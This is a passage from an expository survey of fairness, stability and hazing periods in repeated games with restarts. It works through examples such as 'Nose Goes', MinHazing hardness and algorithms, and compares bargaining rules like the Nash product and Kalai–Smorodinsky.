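The largest sum, 1.9, comes from (C, D), but this gives player 1 only 0.1, and both floors are 0.3. The best equal outcome mixes (D, C) and (C, D) almost evenly and gives each player about 0.926, for a total of 1.85. (Tossou and colleagues report 0.92 each.) Stable plans can reach a slightly higher total by giving player 1 an average just above 0.3. As that average falls towards 0.3, the total approaches 1.888 but never reaches it, because at exactly 0.3 player 1 could do as well by defecting in every round, and no choice of opening moves would keep it to the plan. No stable plan therefore maximises welfare, since another always has a slightly higher total. The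 equal outcome is Pareto-optimal, and its total is only about 2% below the limit.

### Why symmetric games allow all three

For symmetric games, Fleischmann and colleagues combine the halfway point on the diagonal with Theorem 12. The result is their Corollary 13. Let (x, y) be an action pair with the largest sum of payoffs, and let w be half of that sum. If some action pair a has d₁(a) < w and d₂(a) < w, then alternating between (x, y) and (y, x) is the goal sequence of a stable plan that is limit-utility fair, Pareto-optimal and welfare-maximising. In terms of long-run averages, the proof takes four steps:

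1. Suppose (x, y) pays h to player 1 and l to player 2. By symmetry, (y, x) pays l to player 1 and h to player 2. Over the two rounds, each player averages (h + l)/2 = w, so the plan is limit-utility fair.
2. The condition on a is the condition in the first part of Theorem 12, with v₁ = v₂ = w. Repeating a for long enough before the alternation therefore makes the plan stable.
3. Every round of the alternation pays the largest sum in the stage game. No plan can have a higher average sum, so this one maximises welfare.
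4. A plan that gave one player a higher average and the other at least as much would also have a higher average sum. By step 3, no such plan exists, and so the plan is Pareto-optimal.

If x and y are the same action, the players simply repeat one action pair, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* studies turn-taking in a similar class of games without restarts, where the outcomes with the largest total payoff give the players unequal payoffs and need not be equilibria of the stage game.

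Both players have the same floor f in a symmetric game, so the condition is simply that f is below w:

| Symmetric game | w | f | Stable plan with all three properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Game with C₁, C₂ and D | 8.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Group project | 1 | 1 | Yes, although the condition fails |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.5 | 1 | No stable plan |

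In the group project, another example from Fleischmann and colleagues, two agents earn 1 each if they take on different tasks and nothing if they choose the same one. Whatever one agent does, the other can get 1, so the floor equals the best average and no action pair meets the condition in Corollary 13. But dividing the tasks the same way in every round is an equilibrium of the stage game and therefore stable, and it has all three properties. The condition is thus sufficient but not necessary.

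Theorem 12 leads to a stronger result: in terms of averages, a symmetric game either has a stable plan with all three properties or has no stable plan. Any stable plan gives each player at least f, so the two averages add up to at least 2f, but they cannot add up to more than 2w. If f is above w, no stable plan exists. If f equals w, every stable plan gives both players exactly w and so has all three properties. If f is below w, Corollary 13 applies. Fleischmann and colleagues also show that every symmetric game with two actions per player has a stable plan, because it has a stage equilibrium in fixed actions that the players can repeat. Every such game therefore has a stable plan with all three properties.

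When players start without assigned roles, efficiency can even require equality. *Egalitarianism and efficiency in repeated symmetric games* (Bhaskar, 2000) considers equilibria in which both players use the same strategy in games such as the Battle of the Sexes, and shows that the efficient ones must be egalitarian. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) explains that identical strategies can lead to different roles only if the players first randomise and then follow a convention that assigns roles based on the outcome. If the convention makes the roles very unequal, both players have a reason to hold out for the better one.

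Holding out for a preferred outcome can lower both players' payoffs. Suppose two players in the Battle of the Sexes agree to keep returning to the first place where they meet, so that the winner gets 3 a round and the loser 2. If both give way with the same constant probability each round until they meet, that probability is only about 2% in equilibrium at β = 0.99. The delay cancels the advantage of winning, and each player expects a discounted average of 2.00, no more than the loser gets. If they agree to alternate after the first meeting instead, each gives way with a probability of about 47% and expects about 2.48. The second convention is efficient partly because it treats the players equally.

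### Averages and totals

The proof of Corollary 13 compares long-run averages, but the paper's definitions of Pareto optimality and maximum welfare compare totals. Under Definition 6, one plan surpasses another if, as β approaches 1, the discounted total of the payoff differences tends to a positive limit for one player and to a limit of at least zero for the other. A plan is Pareto-optimal if it is stable for all sufficiently patient players and no other stable plan surpasses it. Definition 7 uses joint payoffs. Let sₜ be the sum of both players' payoffs in round t of a stable plan and s′ₜ the sum in another. The first plan is welfare-maximising if, for every other stable plan,

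(s₀ − s′₀) + β(s₁ − s′₁) + β²(s₂ − s′₂) + …

tends to a limit of at least zero as β → 1. Unlike a comparison of averages, both definitions count the hazing period.

This affects the recipe in Theorem 12. In the three-action game, the players could start alternating after three rounds of (D, D), as in the calculation above, or after (D, D) and (C₂, C₂). Both plans give each player an average of 8.5, but each player's total tends to be 8.5 higher with the shorter opening. Under the literal definitions, the plan with three rounds of (D, D) is therefore neither Pareto-optimal nor welfare-maximising, and the corollary cannot hold for a plan with needless hazing.

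Even when the hazing is as small as possible, the corollary does not always hold literally for maximum welfare, and the three-action game is a counterexample. Any stable plan that gives both players 8.5 on average has to begin with (D, D), because every other action pair lets at least one player get 11 or more in the first round. In the second round, neither player can choose C₁, because the other would average 9 by defecting. The best joint payoff without C₁ is 11, from (C₂, D) or its mirror image. The joint payoff over the first two rounds is therefore at most 2 + 11 = 13, which is 21 less than two rounds of alternation.

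An unequal plan needs less hazing. It starts with three rounds of (C₂, D), which each give 0 to player 1 and 11 to player 2, and then repeats (D, C₁), (C₁, D), (C₁, D). The long-run averages are about 5.67 for player 1 and 11.33 for player 2. A serial defector always averages less than 5.67 in player 1's role and less than 11.33 in player 2's role, so the plan is stable. The joint payoff from the first three rounds is 33, which is 18 less than three rounds at the maximum of 17. In the limit, the joint total is thus at least 3 higher than under any plan with equal averages.

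Under Definition 7 as written, equality and maximum welfare are therefore incompatible in this game, although Corollary 13 applies to it. The unequal plan's advantage is 3 points over infinitely many rounds, while player 1 loses almost 3 points in every round. Comparing averages removes this oddity and makes the corollary correct, so from here on "Pareto-optimal" and "welfare-maximising" refer to long-run averages.

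### When no stable plan is fair

Some games have no limit-utility fair plan at all. The simplest are those in which one player earns more than the other under every action pair, so that the diagonal misses the available averages altogether. Rescaling both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1 helps in such a game if it moves the region onto the diagonal and a stable plan can reach the equal point. Fleischmann and colleagues give an example in which it does not help, under the name "Doomed to suffer":

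| | P | S |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **S** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The payoffs already run from 0 to 1 for both players. The two payoffs sum to 1 for every action pair, so every pattern of play is Pareto-optimal and welfare-maximising, and alternating between (P, P) and (S, S) would give each player an average of 1/2. But player 2 can get 1 in every round by choosing S, so it will not accept a plan that ever includes (P, P). Repeating (S, S) is stable, and every stable plan leaves player 1 with 0, even though this looks like the most favourable case in the drawing.

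Player 2's safe action causes this outcome, not the freedom to leave. Player 2's maximin value is 1, so the outcome would be the same if the partners had to stay together, and randomising would not change it either. The outcome is unequal in payoffs, because one player always gets everything, but equal in gains above the maximin values, because both players gain nothing.

Other games have no stable plan, fair or unfair. In the version of rock-paper-scissors that Fleischmann and colleagues use, a win pays 1 and a loss or draw pays nothing. A player can beat any action announced in advance, so both floors are 1. Only one player can win each round, so they cannot both average 1. A player who averages less than 1 does better by beating one new partner after another. Matching pennies has the same problem. Each player shows one side of a coin, and one wins 1 if the sides match while the other wins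 1 if they differ. This game is asymmetric and has two actions per player, so the result for small symmetric games does not extend to asymmetric ones.

These failures depend on restricting players to fixed actions. Fleischmann and colleagues leave randomised plans to later work because a player could not easily check whether a partner had randomised as agreed. They suggest cryptographic protocols as a possible solution. In these two games, however, checking is unnecessary. If one player chooses each action with equal probability, the other gets the same expected payoff whatever it does, so it has nothing to gain from cheating.

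In matching pennies, playing randomly forever is stable and pays each player 1/2 in expectation. It also has all three properties, because the payoffs in every outcome sum to 1. In rock-paper-scissors, random play pays each player only 1/3 because of the draws, while taking turns at winning would pay 1/2. Because random play pays less, it can serve as a hazing period. For patient players, seven rounds of it are enough to make alternating wins stable. The first winner gets the agreed win in the eighth round and is due to lose in the ninth. Defecting in the ninth round would secure a second win, but the player's expected average would be (7/3 + 2)/9 ≈ 0.48, still below the 0.5 from taking turns.

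## Who pays for reaching the fair phase

Two players have to get through the hazing period before they can start sharing equally, and one of them may bear most of the losses from it. Limit-utility fairness does not count these losses, but the player still suffers them, and a player whose partnerships keep ending suffers them repeatedly.

### What a restart costs

Fleischmann and colleagues compare every round with v, the player's average payoff over the goal sequence. The hazing cost of an action pair is v minus the payoff that the player gets from it. The threshold of the pair is d − v, where d is again the most the player could get while the partner keeps to the plan. A plan is stable for sufficiently patient players exactly when, for both players and in every round,

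hazing costs of all earlier rounds > threshold of the current round.

The left-hand side is what the player would lose by repeating those rounds with someone new, and the right-hand side is the gain from defecting now. This is a rearrangement of the earlier condition on a serial defector's average. No loss has accumulated before the first round, so the threshold for that round must be negative for both players.

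Berker and Conitzer illustrate the condition with a symmetric game whose actions are also called D, C₁ and C₂, but with other payoffs than in the game above:

| Both players choose | Payoff to each | Most a player can get against this action | Hazing cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| C₁ | 5 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| C₂ | 8 | 14 | 0 | 6 |

The plan is to play D, then C₁, then C₂ forever. By the time players reach C₁, each has lost 4, which is more than its threshold of 3. By C₂, each has lost 4 + 3 = 7, and defecting would gain only 6. The losses from a restart come one and two rounds after the gain, so a player with discount factor β stays only if 4β + 3β² ≥ 6, which requires β to be at least about 0.90.

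Other openings either fail to deter defection or make the players lose more than necessary. If the players start with C₁, a serial defector gets 11 in every round. If they go from D straight to C₂, a defector gains 6 and loses only 4. The opening D, C₁, C₁ is stable, but each player loses 10. In any stable opening, each player loses at least 7, because the loss has to exceed 6 and the payoffs are whole numbers.

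In an opening with the lowest total cost, the cost can rise from one round to the next. In another example from Berker and Conitzer, one action costs 5 and can come first, while a second costs 6 but has a threshold of 4. The total has to exceed 10. Playing the first action and then the second costs 11. If the cost could never rise between rounds, the players would have to play the first action three times, for a total of 15.

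### An unequal opening that is cheaper for both

When the players' roles differ, each has its own running total, and the cheapest opening can treat them very differently. Fleischmann and colleagues show this with a symmetric game that they call "Nose Goes", presumably after the children's game in which the last person to touch their nose gets the unwanted chore:

| What the players choose | What they get |
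|---|---|
| Both choose C | 99 each |
| One chooses D and the other C | 100 for the player of D, nothing for the player of C |
| One chooses H₁ and the other H₂ | 5 for the player of H₁, 50 for the player of H₂ |
| Any other combination | Nothing for either |

The goal is to play (C, C) forever. Its threshold is only 1, so an opening that lost each player 2 points would be enough to deter the players from deviating. But the game has no opening with a loss that small. The plan cannot start with C, because the partner could then get 100 in every first round. Every other action pair gives one player 5 and the other 50, or gives both nothing.

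| Opening before (C, C) | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (H₁, H₂) | 94 | 49 | 143 |
| (D, D) | 99 | 99 | 198 |
| (H₁, H₂), then (H₂, H₁) | 143 | 143 | 286 |

All three plans are stable and limit-utility fair, since both players earn 99 in every round after the opening. The first has the lowest joint loss, but player 1 loses 45 points more than player 2. Using (D, D) would equalise the losses, but player 1 would lose another 5 points and player 2 another 50. Player 1 can still object to the choice of roles, because the mirror image (H₂, H₁) has the same joint loss and gives player 1 the smaller loss.

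The three-action game in which alternation yields 8.5 each is less clear-cut. The opening that reaches strict alternation with the smallest loss is (D, D) followed by (C₂, D). Player 1 gets nothing in the second round and player 2 gets 11, so over the two rounds player 1 gives up 16 and player 2 only 5. With the opening used earlier, (D, D) and then (C₂, C₂), each player gives up 14.

The equal opening nevertheless leaves the players further apart. After it, the player who takes the first good turn keeps the full 8.5-point lead that comes with it. After the unequal opening, player 1 takes the first good turn, which cuts their deficit from 11 points to 2.5. The players could not reverse the order, because a player must have lost more than 8.5 points before being trusted with a payoff of 17, and player 2 has lost only 5. So with an alternating goal, losses in the opening alone do not show who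 has lost more overall.

### Why the cheapest opening is hard to find

Fleischmann and colleagues define a problem called MinHazing, in which the task is to find a stable opening whose joint cost stays within a given limit. The input is a goal sequence and the hazing costs and thresholds of all action pairs. They prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of famously difficult problems. Berker and Conitzer had already proved this for symmetric play.

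Both proofs use the unbounded subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether a target can be reached exactly by adding given whole numbers, using each as often as one likes. Take the numbers 6, 9 and 20 and the target 43. The corresponding game has four cooperative actions, which give each player 43, 37, 34 and 23 if both choose the same one. The last three therefore have hazing costs of 6, 9 and 20 relative to the first. Defecting from the first action gives 85, a gain of 42 over the goal, and the remaining payoffs are set so that no other temptation or opening matters. Each player has to lose at least 43 before the goal phase, and an opening in which each loses exactly 43 exists if and only if the subset-sum problem has a solution. In this example it has none, and the smallest sufficient loss is 44 per player, reached as 20 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6.

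However, the hardness is "weak", meaning that it depends on payoffs with many digits. When the payoffs are moderate whole numbers, a method whose running time grows with their size can still be fast. Berker and Conitzer show that this no longer holds if the payoffs can be arbitrary fractions.

### Algorithms for symmetric play

Berker and Conitzer offer three methods for players who always choose the same action as each other. The first is a dynamic program, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it. The players' safe next actions depend only on how much they have lost so far, so the program needs one entry for each possible loss. In the game with payoffs of 4, 5 and 8, only D is available at a loss of 0, and it raises the loss to 4. From there, D raises it to 8 and C₁ to 7. Both exceed the required 6, and the program picks 7. With n actions and a goal threshold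 of Δ, the running time is proportional to nΔ.

In the second method, players group all repetitions of an action together and sort the groups by threshold, which neither changes the total nor makes the plan unstable. They then only have to choose how often to use each action. This is an integer program with n unknowns, whose size does not grow with the payoffs, and standard software can solve it.

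The third method, an approximation scheme, finds an opening whose cost is at most a fraction ε above the minimum, in time proportional to n log n + n/ε². It rounds the larger hazing costs to a coarse grid and fills the remaining gap with an action whose hazing cost is small.

Berker and Conitzer timed the methods on random games, averaging 5,000 trials for each data point. They drew cooperation payoffs from between 0 and 30, and varied the number of actions and the maximum payoff from defecting. The dynamic program was faster than the integer program throughout the main tests, but it slowed down as the maximum defection payoff rose. With 30 actions, the integer program became faster when that maximum reached about 1,500. The approximation scheme took longer for smaller ε, as expected. So the worst-case hardness need not be an obstacle in practice, at least in random games of this kind.

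An efficient plan that a computer can find is not necessarily one that a population will adopt. For the prisoner's dilemma, Russell and colleagues give the shortest possible hazing period directly. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, the players have to defect together for

⌊(T − R)/(R − P)⌋ + 1

rounds, where the brackets mean rounding down. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 this gives two rounds. If plans consist of seven chosen actions, the last of which repeats for ever, 17 of them are stable for very patient players, and only one of these has the highest payoff. Its followers do badly in a mixed population, because followers of the other stable plans defect against them at some point. In the simulations by Russell and colleagues, the share of starting populations that ended up with the best plan fell as plans became longer.

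### Keeping two totals at once

Sorting by threshold no longer works when the players have different roles, since a single action pair may be safe for one player and tempting for the other, or cost one player something and repay the other. Fleischmann and colleagues therefore keep track of both totals. Their dynamic program solves a restricted problem, MaxWelfareMinHazing, in which every round of the goal sequence has the largest joint payoff in the game. It can be pictured as a search on a grid, with player 1's accumulated loss on one axis and player 2's on the other:

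1. Start at (0, 0), where neither player has lost anything.
2. From each point, try every action pair whose threshold is below the accumulated loss for both players, and move by its two hazing costs.
3. Drop a move if it makes either total negative, raises the joint total above a bound B, or leads to a point already visited.
4. Among the points where both totals are high enough for the goal sequence, keep the one with the lowest joint total, and trace the path back to the start.

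In "Nose Goes", the first moves lead to (94, 49), (49, 94) and (99, 99), and the search settles on one of the first two. (The printed pseudocode also lets through moves where the loss exactly equals the threshold. The condition for stability is strict, so an implementation should exclude them.)

The rules for dropping moves are safe because the goal maximises welfare. No action pair has a higher joint payoff than the goal, so the joint total never falls, and a path that goes above B cannot come back down. A player with a negative total would have earned more than its long-run average and would leave to earn it again. If a path returns to the same point, the players can skip the rounds in between. The totals are multiples of 1/r, where r is the length of the goal sequence, so there are on the order of r²B² points to search. The running time is O(poly(n)r²B²). It grows at most in proportion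 to r²B² times a polynomial in n, which is now the number of action pairs. Fleischmann and colleagues report no run-time tests.

The bound B comes from any stable plan that the players already know, such as the recipe in Theorem 12 of repeating one action pair for long enough. This recipe can divide the losses very unevenly. Suppose player 1 loses 100 points and player 2 loses 1 in each round of the chosen pair, and each has to lose more than 50 in total. The players then need 51 rounds, in which player 1 loses 5,100 points and player 2 loses 51. Fleischmann and colleagues state a general upper limit for the combined loss under this recipe, but it is too low in such cases. Here it would be only 201, while the players lose 5,151 between them, so it is safer to calculate B from the plan itself.

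The method fails for goals that do not maximise welfare, including fair goals in games where equality lowers the sum of payoffs. In the earlier game with meetings worth (2, 1) and (0, 2), the equal goal gives a joint payoff of 8/3 per round, while a meeting at A gives 3. Adding a meeting at A to the opening therefore reduces the joint total by 1/3. Fleischmann and colleagues call this reduction "unhazing". The search can no longer discard a path with a high total, because later rounds might lower it. A cap on each player's total would keep the search finite, but the best opening might exceed the cap. In symmetric games, the players can avoid the problem by choosing an equal goal that also maximises welfare.

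The program also assumes that the players can be arbitrarily patient. For a fixed β, the threshold of an action pair depends on when the players use it, so the two totals are no longer enough. The program extends to more than two players, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Choosing a less unequal opening

Fleischmann and colleagues point out that their program can minimise any function of the two totals instead of their sum. One could, for instance, minimise

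joint cost + λ × difference between the two costs,

where λ sets the weight of equality. In "Nose Goes" this comes to 143 + 45λ for the unequal opening and 198 for (D, D). Once λ exceeds about 1.22, the program chooses (D, D), which is worse for both players. A weight of at most 1 rules out such choices. At λ = 1 the function is simply twice the larger of the two costs, so minimising it protects whichever player pays more.

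The change requires slightly more than a new formula. The printed program stops extending a path once it finds an opening that meets the goal at a lower joint cost. This works for minimising joint cost, but further rounds could still reduce the difference. B must also be large enough to include openings with a higher joint cost, since with B = 143 the search would never reach (D, D). If the goal is to alternate, the function should also count the first good turn, or it will treat the opening at 14 each as perfectly equal.

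### Drawing roles at random

Another remedy, which Fleischmann and colleagues also analyse, keeps the opening as it is but gives each player who finds a new partner either role with probability 1/2. In "Nose Goes", a player who restarts then loses 71.5 points in expectation, compared with 99 under the equal opening. Players have to stay for at least one round. Otherwise, anyone who drew the bad role would leave at once and draw again, because the bad role loses 94 points.

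Random roles have a stronger effect that Fleischmann and colleagues do not mention. Let V₁ and V₂ be the discounted totals of the whole plan in the two roles. A new partnership is worth (V₁ + V₂)/2 to either player. If the long-run averages are v₁ and v₂, with v₁ smaller, then a new partnership is better than role 1 by roughly

(v₂ − v₁) / (2(1 − β)),

which grows without bound as β approaches 1. Sufficiently patient players in the worse role would therefore leave and hope for the better one. Equal long-run averages are no longer just one option among many, because no other plan is stable. The plan in the three-action game that pays averages of about 5.67 and 11.33 is stable with fixed roles but not with random ones. This does not create fair plans where none existed. In "Doomed to suffer", the players can no longer repeat (S, S) for ever, and no other plan takes its place.

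Random roles also limit how unequal the opening can be. In the example with losses of 5,100 and 51, a player in the bad role would lose another 5,000 points by staying after the first round, but expects to lose only about 2,576 by switching to a new partner. That player leaves, so the plan fails. The opening of "Nose Goes" works because the whole loss comes in the one round that nobody can avoid.

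Random roles equalise only the expected losses. If everyone follows a stable plan, nobody ever restarts, so a player draws a role only once and one partner still loses 94 while the other loses 49. The losses even out only if partnerships sometimes end for other reasons. Russell and colleagues model this in the prisoner's dilemma by letting a partnership restart with probability ε after each round in which both players kept to the plan. If the same happens in "Nose Goes", the opening affects the long-run averages. With fixed roles, these are 99 − 94ε and 99 − 49ε, or 98.06 and 98.51 when one round in a hundred ends in an accidental restart, so the plan is no longer limit-utility fair. With random roles, both players average about 98.29, compared with 98.01 if they always use the equal opening.

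Partners who play several games with each other at once can share the loss without a random draw. Moon and Conitzer (2016), in *Role Assignment for Game-Theoretic Cooperation*, study how to distribute roles across such games. Fleischmann and colleagues cite this work as evidence that switching roles can promote cooperation, but its roles stay fixed once the games have begun, and the benefit comes from combining them well. In its main example, two people serve on two committees, each of which needs a chair. If one person chairs both, cooperation fails because that person can gain by acting selfishly without losing anything later. If each chairs one, the chair of the second committee could gain 2 points once by acting selfishly but would then lose 1 in every later round, so cooperation holds for a discount factor of at least 2/3. The same arrangement would work for two partners who start two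 games of "Nose Goes" side by side. If each takes the bad role in one game, each loses 94 + 49 = 143 points in total, or 71.5 per game.

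## Other rules for choosing a fair outcome

Requiring equal averages can leave both players worse off, as in the coordination game where both prefer (2, 5) to (1, 1). Bargaining theory has rules that avoid this loss and still take account of how the players share the gains. They differ mainly in whether they treat one player's payoffs as comparable with the other's. The choice between them matters only if the players' payoffs differ. Garrido-Merchán notes that when all agents receive the same reward, Pareto optimality and maximum welfare both amount to maximising that reward.

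### The formulas

Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' long-run average payoffs and m₁ and m₂ their maximin values. The players' gains are g₁ = u₁ − m₁ and g₂ = u₂ − m₂. Let G₁ be the largest gain player 1 could have without pushing player 2 below its maximin value, and let G₂ be the equivalent for player 2.

| Rule | What it maximises |
|---|---|
| Maximin | The smaller of u₁ and u₂ |
| Leximin | The smaller of u₁ and u₂, then the larger |
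| Egalitarian bargaining solution | The smaller of g₁ and g₂, then the larger |
| Nash product | g₁ × g₂, with neither gain negative |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The smaller of g₁/G₁ and g₂/G₂ |

If the best equal outcome is Pareto-optimal, maximin selects it, because an outcome with a higher minimum would be better for both players. Maximin is indifferent between (1, 1) and (1, 3). Leximin adds a tie-breaker that selects (1, 3), so of the two rules, only leximin guarantees Pareto optimality.

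The egalitarian bargaining solution applies leximin to gains instead of payoffs. In "Doomed to suffer", leximin over payoffs would select 1/2 each, which player 2 would refuse because it can secure 1 in every round. The egalitarian solution leaves player 1 with 0 and player 2 with 1.

The Nash product depends on percentage changes in the players' gains, so at its maximum no available change can raise one player's gain by 1% without lowering the other's by about 1% or more. Some work on learning agents does not subtract the maximin values from the payoffs. Murphy, for example, calls a joint policy fairness-optimal if it maximises the product of the payoffs.

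### One game under every rule

In the prisoner's dilemma from Tossou and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.8, (C, D) gives the first player 0.1 and the second 1.8, and (D, C) gives them 1.8 and 0. Both players have a maximin value of 0.3.

The frontier is the straight line between the two lopsided outcomes, on which

18u₁ + 17u₂ = 32.4.

Mutual cooperation gives payoffs below the line joining the payoffs of (C, D) and (D, C). The players get equal payoffs at one point on this line, 32.4/35 ≈ 0.926 each, by playing (C, D) in 18 of every 35 rounds and (D, C) in the other 17. Maximin and leximin select this point. The egalitarian solution does too, because the players' maximin values are equal.

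In terms of gains, the line is 18g₁ + 17g₂ = 21.9. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so the Nash product is largest when 18g₁ = 17g₂ = 10.95. The gains are then about 0.608 and 0.644. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses each player's largest possible gain, which is 21.9/18 ≈ 1.217 for the first player and 21.9/17 ≈ 1.288 for the second. It gives each player half of that maximum, which is the same point that maximizes the Nash product.

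The table also includes the equal-loss rule, under which both players fall equally far short of the best payoff each could hope for. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) treats this rule as another basic notion of fairness.

| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Rounds at (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.100 | 1.800 | 1.900 | 100% |
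| Largest sum with both at 0.3 or more | 0.300 | 1.588 | 1.888 | 88.2% |
| Equal payoffs, leximin, egalitarian | 0.926 | 0.926 | 1.851 | 51.4% |
| Nash product, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.908 | 0.944 | 1.852 | 52.5% |
| Product of payoffs | 0.900 | 0.953 | 1.853 | 52.9% |
| Equal loss | 0.891 | 0.963 | 1.853 | 53.5% |

Equal payoffs give a sum about 0.05 per round below the largest possible. Each player's payoff differs by at most 0.04 between the fairness rules. In this game, whether the players use a fairness rule matters much more than which one they use.

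These figures assume that the players can coordinate their turns. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) counts a result as fairness-optimal if its product of payoffs is at most 5% below the highest product players can reach by randomising independently. Here that highest product comes from payoffs of about 0.78 and 0.87, and both players would do better by taking turns.

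### What the original papers assumed

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product rule from four conditions on a reasonable agreement. No other available outcome may be better for both players. If the situation is symmetric, the players must gain equally. If some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the choice must stay the same. Finally, the choice must not depend on the scale of either player's utility, since multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents.

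The proof starts by rescaling the gains so that the outcome with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains totaling more than 2, because mixing such an outcome with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit into a larger symmetric region with the edge x + y = 2, where symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable outcomes from this region does not change the choice.

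In the game above, rescaling already makes the region symmetric, so the last step is unnecessary. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can differ only when the frontier bends. The condition about removed outcomes is controversial because it makes the players' unused opportunities irrelevant (Kıbrıs 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*). Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced it with a monotonicity condition, which requires that a player not end up worse off when new outcomes become available without changing the other player's best possible payoff.

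*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduces a stronger condition, that making new outcomes available never leaves anyone worse off. Together with symmetry, a weak form of efficiency and independence from constants added to the payoffs, this condition leads to equal gains.

A small example shows how the conditions work. Both players get 0 if they disagree, and they can mix the available outcomes as they like. At first these are (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and then two more become available:

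| Available outcomes | Nash product | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| (1, 0.7) added | 1, 0.7 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| (2, 0) also added | 1, 0.7 | 1.17, 0.58 | 0.77, 0.77 |

Under the Nash product, adding the option (1, 0.7) lowers player 2's payoff, even though player 2 could now get more for any given payoff to player 1 between 0 and 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids this, but it then lowers player 2's payoff when adding (2, 0) raises player 1's best payoff. Only the equal-gains rule never leaves a player worse off when the options improve.

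The leximin tie-breaker achieves full efficiency but loses this protection. If the best available outcome is (1, 3) and player 1 cannot get more than 1, player 2 gets 3 under the tie-breaker. Once (2, 0) becomes available, the players can equalise at 1.5 each, which halves player 2's payoff.

With more than two players, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs a similar tie-breaker to be fully efficient. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) derives a leximin version from axioms.

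Bargaining theory supports the Nash product, as do the axioms. Kıbrıs describes a result of Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky about two players who take turns making offers until one accepts. As the players become more patient, their equilibrium agreement approaches the outcome that maximizes the Nash product. The rule can therefore serve as a prediction about self-interested bargainers as well as a standard of fairness.

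### Whether the payoffs are comparable

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the listed utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This does not mean that Bill did better, because the two utility scales are arbitrary. If the two can also trade money, and both value it in roughly the same way over the relevant range, Nash's solution gives them equal profits. If the listed numbers were sums of money, the best trades would create a total profit of 18, and Bill would pay Jack enough to leave each with 9.

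The next table shows how much the results depend on the payoff scales in the game from Tossou and colleagues. One version doubles all of player 1's payoffs, and the other adds 0.5 to each. Nothing else changes. The table converts the results back to the original units so that they can be compared.

| Rule | Original game | Player 1's payoffs doubled | 0.5 added to player 1's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
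| Equal payoffs | 0.926, 0.926 | 0.623, 1.246 | 0.683, 1.183 |
| Equal gains | 0.926, 0.926 | 0.721, 1.142 | 0.926, 0.926 |
| Nash product, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.908, 0.944 | 0.908, 0.944 | 0.908, 0.944 |
| Product of payoffs | 0.900, 0.953 | 0.900, 0.953 | 0.650, 1.218 |
| Largest sum | 0.100, 1.800 | 1.800, 0 | 0.100, 1.800 |

Limit-utility fairness requires the most comparability, because payoffs can only be equal in a meaningful sense if the players' utilities share both a unit and a zero point. Equalising gains over the maximin values needs only a common unit, since those values provide the zero points. The Nash product and Kalai–Smorodinsky need neither. Maximising the sum of payoffs also needs a common unit. Doubling player 1's payoffs moves the largest sum to the outcome player 1 likes best, but it makes the two equality rules choose that outcome less often, because each occurrence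 now counts for more.

Someone chooses the reward numbers for artificial agents, which can be an argument for comparing rewards between agents. If one operator runs two delivery robots and measures both rewards in minutes of delay, equal averages mean equal delays. Rachmilevitch mentions a similar case in which payoffs stand for willingness to pay. If payoffs are not comparable, it is hard to say what equality would mean, and Rachmilevitch asks what reason there could be "to equate meaningless numbers".

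But designers often choose reward scales for convenience. Doubling all of an agent's rewards, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which strategy earns it the highest average, so its behaviour is no evidence of which scale is right. If the agents belong to different owners, an owner can also cheat by misreporting the scale. If player 1's owner reports payoffs half as large as the true ones, the rule of equal payoffs gives player 1 a true average of 1.223 instead of 0.926, while player 2 gets only 0.611.

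Ignoring scale can also be a principle of justice in its own right. Rachmilevitch considers two people dividing a pie who would pay different amounts for it. If the rule ignores scale, neither person's share depends on how strongly the other wants the pie.

However, scale invariance does not prevent every kind of misreporting. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation over a tariff between 0 and 1, in which the European Union wants a low rate and a candidate country wants a high one. If both payoffs are linear in the rate, maximizing the Nash product gives a rate of 1/2. If the candidate's payoff is instead the square root of the rate, which makes the candidate risk-averse, the rate falls to 1/3. Each side therefore does better by pretending to be less risk-averse than it is.

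Rachmilevitch also shows that the two approaches are related. Suppose a two-player rule must give each player at least the smaller of two payoffs. One is what the player would get under equal gains, and the other is what the player would get under the largest sum that leaves both players at or above their disagreement payoffs. The Nash product is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule that meets this requirement. If equal losses replace the largest sum, Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only scale-invariant rule that qualifies, even without assuming continuity. In the game above, player 1's 0.908 lies between 0.891 under equal losses and 0.926 under equal gains. With three or more players, no scale-invariant rule meets the requirement based on equal gains and the largest sum.

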